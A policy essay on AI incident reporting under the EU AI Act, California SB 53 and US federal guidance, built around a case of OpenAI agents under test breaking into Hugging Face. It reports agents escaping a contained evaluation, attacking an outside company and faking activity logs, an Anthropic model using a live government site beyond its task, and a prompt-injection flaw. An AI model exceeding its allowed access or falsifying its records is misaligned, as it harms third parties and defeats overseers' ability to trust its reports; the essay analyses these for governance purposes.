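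The Omnibus also made the AI Office, the supervisor within the Commission, a recipient of reports. A company normally reports serious incidents there if it developed both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it. Exceptions include medical devices, critical infrastructure and some systems from financial institutions.

The law firm network act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report to the AI Office, and that the Commission has published a separate template for these reports. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

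### One faulty device, two reports

In a hypothetical example, one fault causes two kinds of harm. Twenty hospitals use software that reads heart tracings. Over a year it reads tracings from 600 men and 400 women who are having heart attacks, and misses the attack in 30 of the men (5%) and 60 of the women (15%). One of those 60 women goes home and suffers permanent heart damage. MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, confirms that a device like this may fall under both medical device law and the AI Act.

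| | The woman's injury | The difference between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Medical device law | AI Act, Article 73(10) |
| Recipient | Medical device authority | The authority each country chooses for these reports |
| What makes it reportable | One serious injury | A serious breach of rights that affects many people |
| Vocabulary | Device codes, such as "false negative result" | Point (c) of the definition, plus a description |
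| Who else hears of it | Other device authorities, if device law requires it | Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body; the Commission |

The injury is fairly easy to report because it happened to one patient on one day. The discrimination is much harder to notice. In the earlier X-ray example, only someone with results from many hospitals, most likely the manufacturer, could calculate that the miss rate was higher for patients with COPD than for those without it.

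The manufacturer might also deny that the difference breaches fundamental rights. The draft guidance gives a similar example, a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds, but the company could argue that its software merely performs badly on some heart tracings. If the authorities accepted this argument, they would receive no reports under the AI Act, and the only records would be separate injury reports with the same code.

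If the manufacturer does send both reports, they could be linked in several ways. A country may choose its medical device authority to receive the AI Act report, in which case both reports go to the same office. The Commission's draft template also has a field for other reporting obligations, where the manufacturer can refer to the injury report. Its fields for the serial number and software version would help confirm that both reports concern the same product.

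An equality body would find this harder. The Omnibus lets it request documents that authorities hold under the AI Act, but the injury reports are filed under medical device law, so it would need another legal power to see them. Article 73 does not require anyone to combine the two records.

### Draft guidance and comments on overlap

The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. In the notice that opened the consultation, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked for examples of how the rules interact with other reporting duties. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The thresholds for serious harm are therefore still provisional.

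Lawyers disagree somewhat about how well the draft handles overlap. Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks the sector exemptions prevent redundant reports and ensure legal certainty. Freshfields is more cautious, noting that a personal data breach may need a separate report under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and that the Commission has promised more detail on how the laws interact. The heart software example supports the cautious view, since one fault already requires two reports and a leak of the patients' data could require a third.

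The Omnibus does little about this. It allows the Commission to limit some AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection, and requires guidelines on avoiding duplication by 1 August 2027. But both measures concern matters such as risk management, documentation and quality control, and neither covers incident reporting under Article 73.

### When the duties start

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 73 was due to apply.

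The Omnibus kept Article 73's start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Since Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, the likeliest reading is that nobody has to report under it before December 2027, and that makers of medical devices have until August 2028. The Omnibus does not say this explicitly, and the final guidance could usefully settle the question.

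Many older systems will stay outside the Act even after those dates. If a company first sold its heart software before the new rules applied, the Act covers that software only after a significant change to its design, even if the company keeps selling new copies. A missed heart attack would still be reportable under medical device law, but the manufacturer might never have to report the difference between women and men. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a later deadline of 2 August 2030.

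Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only bought itself time. The extra time could help incident reporting if the Commission tests its template on real cases before companies have to use it. The delay also means there are no mandatory reports yet to show whether companies interpret the four harms the same way.

### One channel without one taxonomy

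Companies can report through a single channel without using a single taxonomy, because the channel only determines where a report goes, not how people classify it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has run a single channel since 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements.

According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a manufacturer submits one notification to the national response team in the country where it has its main establishment. ENISA normally receives the notification at the same time, and the national team passes it to the other countries where the product is available. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours, more information within 72 hours and a final report later.

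The platform accepts reports of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and of severe security incidents. Vulnerability reports include the CVE name if there is one, while incident reports include the threat or root cause. Some fields become mandatory only at a later stage, which gives companies time to investigate.

The single channel still serves only one law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that many of these manufacturers also fall under NIS2, so they may have to report the same attack elsewhere. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several laws, including NIS2, DORA and the GDPR.

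A channel like this could handle a report about the heart software without new cause codes. The manufacturer would enter the product, version, date and description once, then mark both injury and discrimination. The medical device authority would receive its usual codes, and the equality body would receive the results for women and men. Both records would have the same case number, so anyone allowed to see both could link them.

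ENISA's platform is only weak evidence that this would work, because its recipients all deal with product security. Medical device authorities and equality bodies have different powers and confidentiality rules. The platform is also too new to have produced results, and ENISA's first report on trends may not appear until September 2028.

### Expert recipients and scattered evidence

The best argument for the exemptions is that sector authorities understand the reports. Staff at a medical device authority know how dangerous a missed heart attack is, and they can compare the software with other ways of reading heart tracings. They also have years of earlier reports. Asking companies to send the same facts to a second authority in another format would take time away from the investigation, and might well produce two slightly different accounts.

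The drawback of separate reporting is that nobody receives all the evidence about one technology. In the earlier example of a language model that drops the word "not", a hospital patient gets a bleeding ulcer and a bank customer is refused a mortgage. If the hospital's product counts as a medical device, its maker reports the ulcer under medical device law. A single refused mortgage is probably below the draft guidance's threshold. The authorities that enforce the AI Act might therefore hear of neither harm, even though the same model caused both.

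The exemptions would also distort statistics. The AI Act's records on medical devices would include discrimination but no injuries, and its records on cars would be empty. Someone who compared sectors using these records could conclude that AI in hospitals is unfair but physically safe.

Much of this problem is avoidable, because authorities could share a company's report without requiring a second one. The Omnibus already requires the AI Office to send a national authority information about the incidents reported to the Office. Sector authorities could have a similar duty to forward a few fields, such as the product, its version, the underlying model and a description of what happened, while keeping their own codes.

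They would first have to identify the reports that involve AI, and the medical device codes often do not show this. A checkbox on the sector's own form for products that use AI would help.

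## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident under different classification schemes

Sector authorities can receive reports when medical devices or cars fail, but no such authority exists for an AI agent that gets out of a company's own test. In July 2026 it became public that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to keep closed, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

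### Below California's threshold

California's SB 53 requires developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the state did not intend the law to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

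*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the break-in with the law's four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No such harm occurred. The fourth covers deception by a model, but only if three conditions are all met.

| Condition | How the break-in compares |
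|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguable; in July the public did not know whether the agents had hidden anything |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Arguably met; the test was for hacking in a closed environment |
| It demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Doubtful; the financial damage was limited and there were no injuries |

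More evidence on the first condition came out in late August, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving the developer. But Snow had given the state's view about two weeks earlier. Arnold and Llerena had already objected that this law makes the duty to report depend on the kind of facts that incident reports are supposed to produce. The third condition might still have excluded the break-in.

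New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition, and that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. Because their definitions are so similar, all three states could miss the same event.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the proposal, which covers conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, but the next incident may not involve confidential information.

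California has another source of information on unreleased models. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could warn officials about a dangerous model, but they contain the company's assessments rather than records of events.

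### Reported in Europe, with or without a duty

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the break-in. The AI Act's separate duty for general-purpose models requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", but commentators disagree on whether the break-in qualifies. Herbosch thinks it does. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the duty applies, because the break-in arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, and the European Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. They link to Herbosch's article in support of a narrow reading of the definition, although its summary describes this incident as reportable.

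Whether the Act applies to laboratory tests at all is also disputed. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that it probably does not, because it exempts testing before a model's release and the reporting duty applies to models already on the market. But the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. Arnold and Llerena also describe only one of the two models involved as unreleased, though OpenAI said that model was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Whether the Act covers the break-in could therefore depend on how lawyers divide responsibility between the two models.

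OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that unintended behaviour with no concrete consequences has no obvious deadline. The code calls for much more information than California does, including a chain of events and a root cause analysis. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

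Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that the office judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both of them requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. If the Commission still had to ask for the number of incidents, the earlier disclosures did not provide enough information for even simple statistics.

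OpenAI does not seem to have reported every incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the company filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents allegedly targeted in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. News reports conflict about a third case, in which agents exchanged messages on a dormant German wiki. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report it, while The Next Web says a Commission spokesman confirmed that the company had. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. If other companies read it broadly, they will appear to have more incidents.

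### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defined a category that fits the break-in much better, the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI, including the agents that companies are testing now.

A control incident occurs when one or more agents, without being instructed to, take significant actions that compromise the rules or safeguards that define the task or keep humans in charge. It does not have to affect anyone outside the company. The AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one in which a system or information is the target.

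The break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, and each company could see only part of what had happened. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face logged over 17,000 events connected with the intrusion but could not determine which model was behind it. Hugging Face could have reported the target immediately, but only OpenAI could confirm the source. A shared case number would let an authority link the two companies' reports, much as a CVE name links records of one software flaw.

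Following an attacker's instructions doesn't count as a control failure. EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal data, would therefore be a cybersecurity problem but not primarily a control incident. This distinction is useful because a company would probably respond differently to an outside attacker than to an agent that exceeded its task on its own.

The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an engineer discovers that a test environment has an open internet connection before any agent uses it, that would probably be a near-miss. If an agent uses the connection to look up the test answers against its instructions, that could be a full control incident, even though nobody is harmed. Under the OECD's definitions, both events would be at most hazards.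 Two databases could therefore publish very different numbers of near-misses from the same reports.

### Twenty visa applications

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October tests the distinction between source and target. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. The copy would not load, so the model went to the State Department's live website and used the actual form. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

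Hoefer is probably right that this looks like a control incident rather than a conventional intrusion. The model left its practice environment, and no attacker had tricked it into doing so. But coders could still disagree. One might decide that incomplete forms nobody processed were not "significant". Another might note that the standard definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote, includes violations of acceptable use policies. If the website forbids test applications, the case could qualify as both kinds of incident even without a break-in.

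The next table applies the definitions to both cases. Except for the California officials' decision on the break-in, the entries are interpretations of the definitions, not official classifications.

| Scheme | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Probably below it |
| OpenAI's proposed addition to SB 53 | Covered | Probably not covered |
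| EU AI Act | Disputed | Probably not a serious incident |
| Control incident | Yes | Probably |
| Cybersecurity incident | Yes, with Hugging Face as the target | Only if a breach of website rules is enough |

The agencies' document leaves severity scores for future work. Without them, a count of control incidents would give the visa forms and the break-in equal weight. Coders would also have to decide whether 20 applications were one incident or 20, a problem that editors of the AI Incident Database also face with repeated errors.

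Better definitions won't speed up reporting if a company notices its incidents late. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident would have removed only the delay between detecting the tip and telling the police.

The federal practices are also voluntary. They advise companies to notify the government, and Hoefer says they create channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. A White House task force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put an official in charge of designing the process. But Fischer and Presta say no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

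The federal definition could still influence state law. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, California's emergency office may designate federal rules or guidance on incident reporting that are equivalent to or stricter than its own and meet certain other conditions. A voluntary document may not qualify, but a later federal rule could.

### Proposals for wider reporting

The US government had been looking for gaps in its guidance before the break-in. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It published the findings in November as IR 8621, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes them. NIST plans to update its standard guide to cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources for model developers. It also wants to clarify how developers, deployers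 and users should divide responsibility, and to work on collecting evidence and sharing information. Most of this work concerns who acts after an incident and what evidence they have, rather than how to classify it.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September by the AI governance think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Only the first two concern which events to report, and they would add near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The others include independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, more reliable ways to identify the agent responsible, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made the repairs and shared the lessons with the industry.

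The remaining recommendation is to try "safe harbors", which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer explains that companies might need this protection because a frank report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a prosecutor as to another developer. Aviation's reporting system offers a similar waiver but excludes accidents and crimes. An AI version would need its own limits, and it is debatable whether it should cover an attack on an outside company.

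Near misses could also produce more reports than an authority can read. Arnold and Llerena suggest broad criteria for brief reports and narrow ones for more demanding disclosures. They would let companies report less urgent events periodically, and combine and anonymize some reports. But combined reports may omit the product and version, which investigators need to connect cases.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that even a better law for frontier developers would cover too little. New York identifies frontier models partly by the computing power and money used to train them. Matias and Zhang would instead look at how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They would also extend reporting to the other companies involved in deploying a system, because developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and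 run, often cannot see what happens after release.

Their argument is strong for a scheme meant to serve every sector. The weapons detector in the Baltimore school case probably required far less computing power than a frontier model, yet its mistake led armed police to handcuff a student. Autonomy alone would not identify that system as dangerous either, but autonomy and setting together might. The drawback is that many more organizations would have to report, including some with no staff who understand the model. Matias and Zhang accept that reporting needs to become cheaper, and call for standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows.

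They also warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. The faked logs make this a practical concern and are a good reason to keep records that an agent cannot alter.

### Categories, thresholds and the duty to investigate

Missing categories were the smallest problem in this case. SB 53 already had a category for deception, and the EU's guidance mentioned cybersecurity breaches. The new category of control incident helps largely because it has a lower threshold that does not require harm.

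The threshold explains why California did not require a report. Lowering it would have given officials an earlier warning but probably little understanding of the causes. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. In Europe, the AI Office did receive a notification but still had to ask for more information months later.

The main failure was that no rule required an independent investigation. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Under the code of practice, the company itself does the root cause analysis. METR and Redwood Research, another research centre, could examine the break-in only because OpenAI let them. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also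 agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. As a result, the factors that HFACS, the aviation scheme for human error, classes as supervision and organization went largely unexamined.

The state can investigate without an incident report, but for a different purpose. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November the attorney general sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The lawsuit may reveal what managers knew, but it could discourage other companies from volunteering information.

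Küsters points out that independent aviation investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. An equivalent body for AI could have decided to investigate the break-in based on a rough description, such as "agent under test entered another company's systems", and chosen the cause codes after the investigation.
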